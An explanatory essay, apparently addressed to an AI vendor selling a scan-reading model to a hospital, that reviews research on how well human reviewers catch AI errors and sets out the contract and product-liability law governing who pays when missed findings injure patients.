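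*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used subtler errors. In the study, 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults made the automatic checks fail. Others stayed hidden because they passed the checks, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

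The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the hidden fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants who met a hidden fault immediately after a visible one fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, compared with 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. With so few cases, the difference could partly be luck, but it is a reason not to rely on a frightening incident to keep reviewers alert.

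Better displays don't necessarily make human oversight more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that showed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully.

### Review in public offices and companies

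Reviewers in these experiments had little to lose by disagreeing with the machine, but employees may have more to lose. Employees may also prefer the same options the machine recommends.

Researchers at the European Commission and a Spanish university tested whether human review prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, some were advised by an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some by one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Those advised by the biased AI followed its advice as often as those advised by the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that doing so might lead them to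 discriminate.

In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 volunteers took part, so their responses are more useful for suggesting explanations than as a measurement. Doctors also know their hospital's interests, such as shorter waiting times in the emergency department.

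Procedures can also make agreement the easier choice. Britain's Home Office uses a program that recommends immigration cases for action. Privacy International, a campaign group, found that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office told the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations and that it sets no targets for either. Both accounts can be true, because an official with a long queue has a reason to accept recommendations even if no manager asks for it.

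*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of public registers that list the algorithms a government uses, raises the same concern. According to one register, caseworkers had the final say over a program called Avola. A participant in the study pointed out that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers made their decisions. They might, for example, be short of time and have to justify any disagreement with the program in writing to quality-control staff.

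### When people and machines do better together

Review can still be useful. The best evidence in the hospital's favour is a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Half the women had the standard service, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was the same.

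Radiologists still read every mammogram in that trial, and the AI directed extra attention to the riskier ones. Under the hospital's plan, the doctor spends the same one minute on every cleared scan. The trial also compared the whole arrangement with existing practice, whereas the catch rate measures only what the reviewer adds. Both comparisons matter, because a system can fail the vendor's test and still improve on current care. If the hospital's doctors currently miss 300 of the 5,000 dangerous findings, a model with weak review that misses 140 would be a real improvement. The vendor should ask for the hospital's present miss rate before it concludes that refusing the sale protects patients.

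Outside medicine, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial on 4,681 reports to a US child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of reports, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of later entering foster care. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The researchers also estimated that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to simulate that comparison because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide.

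The social workers used their own judgment alongside the score. They had information it didn't include, such as the details of the current allegation, they discussed each case, and they could ignore the tool completely. The score seems to have saved them from searching through family histories, so they could focus more on what had recently changed.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which AI also helped pathologists more often than it hurt them. The AI displayed a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those a pathologist became less accurate by adopting the error. So automation bias need not be overwhelming. It may matter that the pathologists were making a diagnosis in each case, whereas the hospital's reviewer mostly confirms that there is nothing to diagnose.

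### The moral crumple zone

Weak review also puts a person's name on the model's mistakes. In our example, one doctor would sign off 95,200 scans a year. If a patient dies of a bleed that the model missed, the record will show that this doctor looked at the scan and approved it.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the companies and managers behind it. She notes that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

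One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor because they thought it had too much. Newspapers blamed human error, but a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to an account that blames only them.

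Her article opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Holding doctors responsible for missed bleeds can make them look harder, but only if they have time to do so. With a minute per scan, a doctor can examine some scans properly only by rushing others. A vendor should be especially wary if the hospital can name the doctor who will sign off but can't say how long the doctor will have for each scan.

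### What a reviewer needs

The experiments suggest why some reviewers catch errors and others don't. The most obvious reason is time, which the vendor can check with a calculation like the one above, dividing reviewer hours by the number of cases. The vendor should count only hours the hospital has scheduled for review, not a share of the hours of doctors who are also treating patients.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the model. In the hospital, that would include the patient's symptoms, earlier scans and, ideally, an opinion the doctor formed before seeing the model's answer. (Independent review by a clinician is also a legal condition for exempting some medical software from US device regulation.) AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends a first reading without AI and a written record of it. This is probably the most valuable change the hospital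 could make. But the dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones when the program was wrong. A full first reading also takes as long as working without the model.

The people checking the AI's output need to be skilled at the task itself. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So the hospital should assign doctors who are good at reading head scans, because a short course on AI can't replace that skill.

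That competence may decline through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation", because the machine takes over the routine work that used to prepare people for its failures. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, another of Elish's cases, is a common example. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, who rarely flew by hand at that altitude, stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Direct evidence about AI is thinner. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but this is an impression rather than a measurement. A hospital could reduce the risk by having its reviewers read some scans each week with the model switched off.

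Finally, the doctor must be able to overrule the model without being penalized. A doctor's suspicion of a bleed should be enough to keep the patient in the hospital until someone has taken a second look. The vendor should ask what happens to doctors after they overrule the model. A doctor who has to write a report after each disagreement, or whose manager tracks how many patients were held back unnecessarily, will learn to disagree less. One remedy is to require a short reason for every decision, or for a random sample of both approvals and refusals, so that agreeing is no longer easier than disagreeing.

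### A test to require before the sale

A hospital could meet all these conditions and still have a poor catch rate. The vendor can't look the rate up in published research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. The vendor therefore needs to measure how often this hospital's reviewers catch this model's errors during ordinary work.

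It can do so by planting errors. Airport security already uses the method, with X-ray machines that insert images of fictitious weapons into passengers' bags. The hospital's version would run during a trial period before the final sale:

1. The vendor collects old scans with a confirmed dangerous finding that the model marked as clear. They should be the model's real misses, because a large, obvious bleed would make the reviewers look better than they are.
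2. The software adds these scans to the doctors' normal queue under invented patient records. The doctors know that planted scans exist, but not which ones they are.
3. As soon as a doctor records a decision, the software reveals the planted scan, so that nobody starts looking for a patient who isn't there.
4. The vendor compares the catch rate with a minimum that both sides agreed before the trial.

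The vendor has to allow for luck when checking whether the reviewers meet the minimum. By the rule of three, if they catch all of about 24 planted scans, the vendor can be 95% confident that they miss no more than 12.5%, the most it can accept. But a single miss would fail them. With 100 planted scans, they can miss up to six and still meet the same standard. A team that really catches 95% would then pass about three times in four, while one that catches exactly 87.5% would pass less than 3% of the time.

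Planting dangerous scans less often would make the test more realistic, but it would take longer. In three months the hospital would review 23,800 cleared scans, of which about 50 would be real misses. Adding 100 planted ones would raise the frequency of dangerous scans from 1 in 476 to about 1 in 160. That would probably make the reviewers a little more alert, so the vendor should assume the test slightly overstates how many misses they would normally catch. Some hospitals may keep planting scans permanently because the extra alertness is useful.

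The vendor should also count false alarms, because a doctor who suspects a bleed in every scan has a catch rate of 100% but doesn't help separate the bleeds from the healthy scans. Even a false alarm rate of 2% on healthy scans would send 1,900 patients a year for a second look. Results should be available for each shift, and for each doctor if there are enough planted scans, since a good average can hide a night shift that catches very little. The hospital shouldn't use the results to punish individual doctors, because that would give them a reason to work out which scans are planted.

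It also helps to have the same doctors read some of the missed scans without knowing the model's answer. In a similar study described by AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists each read 200 examinations alone, with AI, and with AI plus a visual explanation, at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to be wrong but still plausible. If the hospital's doctors catch 85% of the missed scans unaided but 50% after seeing "clear", the hospital should show them the model's answer only after they have read the scan, and try this before hiring more reviewers. If they catch only 50% either way, the scans are hard to read, and the vendor has to improve the model.

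The vendor could also make the reviewers' job easier by adjusting the hospital's model to flag more doubtful scans. Doctors would then have more false alarms to dismiss but fewer missed bleeds to find. In the Nottingham study, readers were better at rejecting the tool's false alarms than they had been at clearing the same cases unaided, and the researchers suggested that vendors concentrate on avoiding misses. The vendor would have to check that the extra alarms still left doctors enough time for review.

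Passing the test once isn't enough, because a hospital's reviewers are likely to be most careful during a trial period, and the Anthropic testers' performance fell within a single session. The vendor should require a retest after about three months, then at regular intervals, and whenever it updates the model or the hospital changes its staffing.

### Signs that the review has stopped working

Between tests, the hospital's records can show that something is wrong. Near-total approval is the best-known sign, but it can mislead when most of the model's answers are right. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors would overturn about 180 cleared scans a year and approve 99.81%, while reviewers who catch 18% would overturn 36 and approve 99.96%. Those approval rates would look the same on a manager's dashboard. The number of confirmed bleeds found on review is much more revealing, since a failing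 review would find 3 a month instead of the 15 the hospital promised.

Other signs are easier to see:

- Review times fall month after month, although the scans are no simpler.
- Doctors spend as long on a difficult scan as on an easy one, or approve a batch of scans within seconds of each other.
- They find far fewer bleeds at the end of a shift than at the start.
- One or two doctors account for nearly all the disagreements with the model.
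- The written reasons for approval are identical.
- Emergency departments report bleeds in patients whose scans a reviewer had approved.

The reviewers' confidence shouldn't reassure anyone, because the programmers were so sure about the faults they had missed. Review times also become less useful once doctors know they are being watched, because a doctor can leave a scan open and look at something else. A test with planted scans is harder to game, because a doctor has to notice the bleed to pass it.

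## Separate what a contract can shift from what it cannot

Suppose the hospital's doctors pass the test and catch 175 of the 200 findings that the model misses in a year. The other 25 patients go home with a dangerous condition, and some of them or their families will sue. One patient dies of a bleed. A court finds both the vendor and the hospital liable and awards the family $8 million. In many places the family can collect the whole sum from either one, which lawyers call joint and several liability.

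The hospital pays the vendor $1 million a year. Their contract disclaims warranties, caps what the vendor can owe the hospital at one year's fees, requires the hospital to indemnify the vendor, and includes the pledge that a doctor will review every scan marked clear. All four terms bind only the vendor and the hospital, and their effect depends on whom the family collects from.

| Term | If the vendor pays the family | If the hospital pays the family |
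|---|---|---|
| Warranty disclaimer | No help to the vendor | Blocks a claim by the hospital that the model wasn't good enough |
| Liability cap | No help to the vendor | Limits what the hospital can recover from the vendor to $1 million |
| Indemnity | The hospital owes the vendor $8 million, if the clause covers the claim | The hospital bears the loss |
| Oversight pledge | The vendor can sue for breach if nobody reviewed the scan | A missed review weakens any claim by the hospital for a share |

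The family gets its $8 million in either column, as long as one of the two can pay.

A liability cap can also limit an indemnity. Many contracts cap both sides' liability, and if such a cap has no exception for indemnities, the hospital owes only $1 million of the $8 million it promised to reimburse. Anthropic's standard terms include that exception, but a vendor that drafts its own contract in a hurry might leave it out.

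Courts usually enforce disclaimers and liability caps in contracts between businesses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller can disclaim the usual warranties in conspicuous wording and limit what it owes for commercial losses. But courts presume that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable.

### Why a disclaimer doesn't defeat the patient's claim

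In May 1955, Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth from a New Jersey dealer for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she was driving at about 20 miles an hour when she heard something crack at the front. The steering wheel spun and the car hit a brick wall. The car was too damaged for anyone to identify the faulty part, and the trial judge dismissed the couple's negligence claims. The jury still found the dealer and the manufacturer, Chrysler, liable for breach of an implied warranty, a promise of basic quality that the law adds to a sale.

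Chrysler relied on the back of the order form. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.*, Francis (1960) described the form as having 65 lines of fine print. The seventh paragraph replaced all other warranties with a promise to make good defective parts the buyer returned to the factory within 90 days or 4,000 miles. New Jersey's highest court held this disclaimer invalid as against public policy, according to *Sales*, Odgers's case note in the *Michigan Law Review*.

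Francis gave several reasons. Claus Henningsen hadn't read the paragraph, and the dealer hadn't pointed it out. An ordinary person who read it would have taken it for an offer to fix the car, without realising that it gave up the right to claim for injuries. Henningsen also couldn't have got different terms from another carmaker. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made 93.5% of American passenger cars in 1958, and all three belonged to a trade association with a uniform warranty.

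A hospital network could make few of these complaints. It has lawyers who read fine print, and it can choose between vendors, so a court would probably hold it to a disclaimer it signed. The patient's position is closer to Helen Henningsen's. The court let her sue even though she hadn't signed the order form, and it extended the same right to anyone else who used the car with her husband's consent.

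Section 18 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement sets out the general rule that disclaimers, limits on remedies and waivers by the purchaser do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product claim for harm to persons from a new product. The patient still has to prove a defect, and the contract can still govern the hospital's own financial losses. The Institute's commentary leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could accept less protection in return for some benefit, but a patient signing a form in an emergency department is unlikely to fit that description.

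### The European rule for software

In the EU, the equivalent rule will soon apply expressly to AI. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Its original wording, "after 9 December", left out products launched on that day, which the old directive didn't cover either. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the 9 to an 8.

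The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The preamble adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

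It is less clear whether a 4% miss rate is a defect. If a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, a court must consider its failure to prevent that harm, and a patient could argue that a bleed detector is similar. The vendor could reply that doctors working alone miss more. But it would struggle to use the defence that nobody could have discovered the problem at the time, because the vendor had already measured it.

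Four articles determine what the hospital's promise can do:

- Under Article 15, no contract term or national law can limit or exclude liability towards the injured person.
- Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. It may shrink if the injured person was at fault.
- Under Article 12, businesses that are liable under the Directive for the same harm can each have to pay all of it.
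- Under Article 14, a business that has paid can pursue the others that are liable under the Directive, as national law allows.

Article 13 matters most when a buyer offers human oversight. If the model is defective and a doctor mistakenly approves its reading of a scan, the vendor still owes the patient full compensation. The doctor's mistake matters only if the vendor tries to recover some of the money.

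Article 14 may not help with that, because it covers manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, and the hospital is only a user. The hospital would count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the model, or if it substantially modified the model outside the vendor's control and then put it into service. Otherwise the vendor has to rely on an indemnity or on national rules for sharing losses, which the Directive preserves. Article 15 doesn't prevent an indemnity, because it protects only the injured person. The European Union even provides for one private arrangement of this kind, in which a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into a product agrees not to seek reimbursement from that company if the software proves defective.

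The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself trigger liability under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rules with JPMorgan's practice of leaving clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. For financial losses like those, the contract may decide who pays.

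The European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

### The buyer that promised to fit the guards

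Without an indemnity, the vendor may not be able to rely on the hospital's oversight pledge. It seems fair that the hospital should pay if it promised to review a scan and nobody did, but a maker of textile machinery made a version of that argument in New York and lost.

In 1970, Proctor & Schwartz sold Comet Fibers a garnett, a machine that uses gears and rollers to straighten clumped fibres into matting. It arrived with no safety devices. The contract required Comet to install all "necessary guards for the exposed moving parts" and to supply disconnect switches as required. Comet put up a mesh fence two or three feet from the machine, whose gate had only a simple latch. Opening the gate didn't stop the machine, and the workers apparently made a habit of running the machine with the gate open.

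Just before closing time on 9 September 1976, Hector Rosado, one of the operators, was kneeling beside the garnett to rake out debris, as instructed. He heard a terrible noise, got up quickly, hit his back on the fence and rebounded towards the machine. The chain and gears severed his thumb and fingers.

Rosado sued Proctor, and Proctor brought Comet into the case. Comet settled with Rosado for $300,000, and a few days into the trial Proctor settled for $200,000. Under New York law, the settlements ended any claim for contribution, which divides a loss between wrongdoers according to their fault. Proctor could still seek indemnity, which moves the whole loss to someone else. Comet had never promised to indemnify Proctor, so Proctor asked the courts to infer that promise from Comet's promise to install guards.

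In *Rosado v. Proctor & Schwartz, Inc*, Titone (1985), writing for a unanimous Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, refused to let Proctor pass its loss to another company. Proctor had argued that strict liability is liability without fault, so a blameless manufacturer should be able to recover from the company that failed to do its job. Titone answered that a manufacturer, unlike an employer who has to pay for an employee's mistake, is liable for its own wrong, because the product was not reasonably safe when it left the factory.

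Titone also considered who was better placed to prevent the accident. Proctor knew the machine's dangers best, and they did not vary from one site to another. If a manufacturer could pass on its duty of care through standard wording in a sales contract, it would have less reason to make its products safe, and the court would be approving the sale of "dangerous, stripped down, machines". At most, Comet had committed a separate breach of contract.

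Proctor had done better with the same clause five years earlier, in a federal appeals court. In *Proctor & Schwartz, Inc. v. United States Equipment Company* (Engel, 1980), Proctor wanted the buyer to repay the $75,000 it had paid to settle with Lamar Norman, who was badly hurt while cleaning another Proctor machine at a Michigan plant. Engel thought it logical for the buyer to supply the guards, since the buyer knew the local law and how it would use the machine. Applying Michigan law, he held that a promise to supply the guards could imply a promise to cover the losses if the buyer didn't supply them.

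That ruling only gave Proctor the chance to prove its case. Proctor would have to show that it had actually been liable to Norman because of the missing guards. The buyer could argue that Norman's own conduct barred his claim, that Proctor was also liable for other faults, or that the settlement was too generous. Proctor had made its case harder by waiting until five days into Norman's trial to formally ask the buyer's subsidiary to take over the defence.

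Its more obvious claim, for breach of contract, had expired because the time limit ran from the buyer's failure to fit the guards, well before the accident. An AI vendor could face the same problem if a hospital never sets up the review system it promised and the first patient sues years later. The vendor could reduce that risk by drafting the pledge as a duty to review each scan, so that each missed review is arguably a new breach.

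One New York judge, Kassal, agreed with the federal approach in his dissent when *Rosado v. Proctor & Schwartz, Inc* was before a lower appeal court. He accepted that strict liability involves a kind of fault, but thought that indemnity should depend on what was fair between Proctor and Comet. Comet had agreed to finish the machine and had apparently not taken up the safety doors and engineering help that Proctor had available. Kassal wanted a jury to decide whether Proctor had reasonably relied on Comet.

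An AI vendor could find support in both approaches. The model misses the same kinds of bleed in every hospital, which is the situation Titone had in mind. But the time and skill of the reviewers differ from one hospital to another, and the vendor can't set their shifts, which is closer to Engel's reasoning. (Whether the vendor should have built the safeguard itself is a separate question.)

The vendor can avoid much of this argument by getting an indemnity in writing. Fein (1984), in *Rosado v. Proctor & Schwartz, Inc*, wrote for the majority in the lower appeal court that the two companies could have clearly provided for indemnification if they had intended it. Titone likewise treated an explicit agreement as the exception to his rule. Neither judge had to decide whether New York would enforce an express indemnity for a machine sold with no guards, and Titone's worry about incentives applies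 to such an indemnity too. That worry would probably carry less weight against a clause that two well-advised companies had negotiated than against standard wording.

The clause has to be specific. New York courts enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence if the intention is unmistakable, while Texas courts require the contract to state that intention in specific terms. The hospital's clause should therefore cover claims by patients and families over missed findings, including claims that the vendor was negligent or that the model's design was defective. A clause that says only "We take responsibility for our use of the system" would invite the dispute that Proctor lost. New York courts won't enforce even a well-worded indemnity for harm that a company caused intentionally.

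### What AI contracts provide

Standard AI contracts deal mostly with intellectual property and the customer's losses. Besides the caps and disclaimers described earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against certain claims that their services infringe intellectual property, but neither makes a similar promise for claims about a patient's injury.

Other vendors' terms also tend to favour the vendor. According to figures from TermScout, a contract analysis company, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. Stanford's legal technology centre, CodeX, published the figures in 2025. A vendor with an indemnity from its customer benefits when the customer's liability is uncapped.

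In early 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about AI harms. The taskforce thought contracts would usually allocate losses from AI. That is convincing for the companies in a supply chain, which nearly all have contracts with one another, but not for the patient. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business in England can't use a contract term or notice to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

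### An indemnity is worth what the buyer can pay

Suppose ten families win a total of $80 million from the vendor. The hospital has agreed to reimburse the vendor in full but can pay only $10 million from its reserves and $20 million from its insurance. The vendor recovers $30 million and bears the other $50 million. If the insurer refuses to pay because the policy excludes AI, the vendor recovers only $10 million and bears $70 million, even though the indemnity is the same.

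The hospital may also have less money when the vendor claims on the indemnity than its accounts suggested when it signed. The same families can sue the hospital directly, and their claims may use up its insurance before the vendor makes its claim. If the hospital goes bankrupt, the vendor will probably have to share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. A start-up that wants to use the model may have almost no money to begin with, so even a broad indemnity from it would give the vendor little protection.

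Insurance used to make such promises more credible. In the US, general liability policies often cover injury claims that the policyholder has agreed to take over from another business. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some of its management and professional liability policies, and this exclusion applies to almost any use of AI.

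Whether these exclusions apply can depend on their definitions. A model that only sorts scans into "clear" and "flagged" might not count as generative AI, but one that also writes the report probably would. Hospitals also have malpractice insurance, which may pay if a doctor carelessly approves a scan. These policies commonly exclude liability that the hospital took on by contract, so the insurer might pay the family for the doctor's mistake but refuse to cover what the hospital owes the vendor under the indemnity.

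Some insurers still cover AI. Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla launched AI liability cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. An insurer needs to know how often a system fails before it can set a sensible price, so a vendor that has measured the model's miss rate and the reviewers' catch rate has an advantage when seeking cover.

Before relying on an indemnity, the vendor should read the hospital's full insurance policies, including any added exclusions, because a one-page certificate of insurance may not mention them. The vendor can also ask to be added to the policy as an additional insured, so that it can claim from the insurer directly. If the hospital is financially weak, a bank guarantee or money held in escrow would be better security. Some public bodies can't legally give an open-ended indemnity, whatever their finances.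 The vendor should also check its own insurance for the same exclusions.

### US laws and lawsuits that affect the vendor

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In our example, neither the vendor nor the hospital could blame the model as if it were a third party. Both could still dispute what caused the death or argue that somebody else was at fault. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation or affect indemnities.

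The AI LEAD Act would go much further. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so it could affect the bargain between vendor and hospital as well as the patient's claim. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin, who is retiring, could not reintroduce it. For now, state law largely determines whether an AI system counts as a product.

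A vendor can also face claims unrelated to product defects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that it only supplies the software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the work of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025, she preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age claims together nationwide.

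Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if the agency theory succeeds, a vendor could be directly liable to applicants even if each customer had promised that its own staff would make the final decision. The vendor could then ask its customers to reimburse it if their contracts cover discrimination claims.

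## Decide whether warning an expert user is enough

The vendor's contract with the hospital doesn't stop a patient from suing, but a warning to the hospital's doctors might defeat part of the patient's claim. American courts have long applied the learned-intermediary doctrine to prescription drugs and medical devices, so a maker that adequately warns the doctor doesn't also have to warn the patient. An AI vendor whose buyer employs doctors or other experts will want the same protection.

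### The arthritis drug that damaged eyesight

Maxine Cornish, who lived in Kansas, took a drug called Aralen every day from November 1958 to December 1962. Doctors used it widely for arthritis, but in a small percentage of patients it destroys cells in the retina, and it permanently damaged her sight. She sued the maker, Sterling Drug, for failing to warn her doctors. The jury awarded her $110,000, later reduced to $80,000, and a federal appeals court upheld the judgment in an opinion that appears on the case-law site Syfert as *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967). (Later courts usually date the case to 1966.)

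Judge McManus called the patient's doctor "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". He reasoned that a doctor who knows about a side effect and its symptoms has an excellent chance of preventing the injury, particularly if it develops slowly.

Sterling had given some warning. The first medical article on the eye damage appeared in October 1959, and in 1960 the company added the risk to its "product card", which its sales representatives gave to doctors. But the jury could have found that doctors didn't regularly consult these cards and might not notice a change in one. Sterling didn't write to every doctor about the problem until January 1963, just after Cornish had stopped taking the drug.

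Sterling also blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. But McManus wrote that if the company had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn them, it was "liable regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done". Sterling lost the case that gave the doctrine its name. An AI vendor that publishes its model's miss rate on page 90 of a system card but never tells the doctors who use the model could lose for much the same reason.

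### Why the doctor can receive the warning

The doctrine has three premises: the doctor understands the risk, judges whether this particular patient should take it, and deals with the patient directly. *A New Intermediary* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, similarly says that doctors can evaluate a drug's risks and benefits and are best placed to explain them to the patient.

The rule is an exception to sellers' usual duty to warn the people their products endanger. Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All* quotes Alabama's highest court, which called the standard for prescription drugs "an understandable exception". Courts have also worried about exposing drug makers to too much liability. California's Supreme Court mentioned that concern when it quoted a draft of the modern rule in Alexi's *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996).

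The final version is section 6(d) of the 1998 Restatement. It requires the maker to give reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks to the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce those risks. If the maker knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will not be in that position, it must warn the patient. A doctor's qualifications are therefore not enough unless the doctor can also act on the warning.

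Section 6 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) applies only to drugs and devices that legally require a health-care provider's prescription. Software that reads scans usually carries a similar restriction in the US, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't, even if a doctor uses it.

### What the warning doesn't excuse

The doctrine applies only to claims that the maker failed to warn. A patient can still sue by claiming that the model's design was defective, however clearly the vendor described the model's misses. In Cornish's case, nobody argued that Sterling had made the drug badly, so the dispute was only about the warning.

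The warning must also be complete. If the hospital's vendor told doctors that the model is right on 99.8% of scans but not that it misses 4% of dangerous findings, the warning would probably be inadequate. A vendor that hides an unfavourable test result can't defend itself by saying it relied on the doctors to protect patients, because it withheld information they needed to do so.

A vendor's sales staff can undo a good warning. In a 1960s case over the antibiotic Chloromycetin, a California court accepted that a drug company could cancel out its printed warnings by promoting the drug too hard. A salesperson who tells the hospital that its doctors can "basically trust" the word "clear" might cancel out the vendor's warnings about the scan model in the same way.

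A vendor that gave a poor warning can still sometimes win, because in most states the patient has to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did. The patient can't show that if the doctor already knew about the 4% and would have approved the scan anyway. The vendor in our example disclosed the figure, so a patient's lawyer would probably focus more on the design claim.

### Where courts require a warning to the patient

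Courts have made exceptions to the learned intermediary doctrine where one of its premises fails. The earliest concern mass vaccination. In the early 1960s, Glynn Davis, 39, took Wyeth's polio vaccine at a public clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, and contracted polio. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Merrill, 1968), the judges overturned a jury verdict for Wyeth because the company had a duty to warn Davis or make adequate provision for someone else to warn him, according to LSU's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense*.

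For an adult like Davis, the chance of catching polio from the vaccine was tiny, but so was the chance of catching it without the vaccine, so a sensible person could have refused the dose. The clinic treated everyone who came, and no doctor weighed that choice for each patient. Davis didn't know he had a choice.

Anita Reyes was eight months old when a nurse at a county health clinic gave her Wyeth's oral polio vaccine in 1970, with no doctor present. Just over two weeks later, doctors diagnosed her with polio, as Wisdom recounts in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*. The nurse had read the package leaflet but didn't pass on the warning, according to LSU's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*. The appeals court followed *Davis* and held Wyeth liable because the company had reason to know that clinics gave out the vaccine this way. Wyeth's warning had reached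 a health professional, but that person wasn't making an individual medical decision.

The exception for contraceptives comes from *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.*, which the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 1985. Carole MacDonald had a stroke after about three years on Ortho's contraceptive pill. The written information for patients mentioned dangerous blood clots but didn't use the word "stroke". The court held that Ortho had to warn her directly. Women choosing the pill were usually healthy and took an active part in the decision, and many saw the doctor only once a year. Federal rules already required a leaflet for patients, so Ortho could clearly warn them directly.

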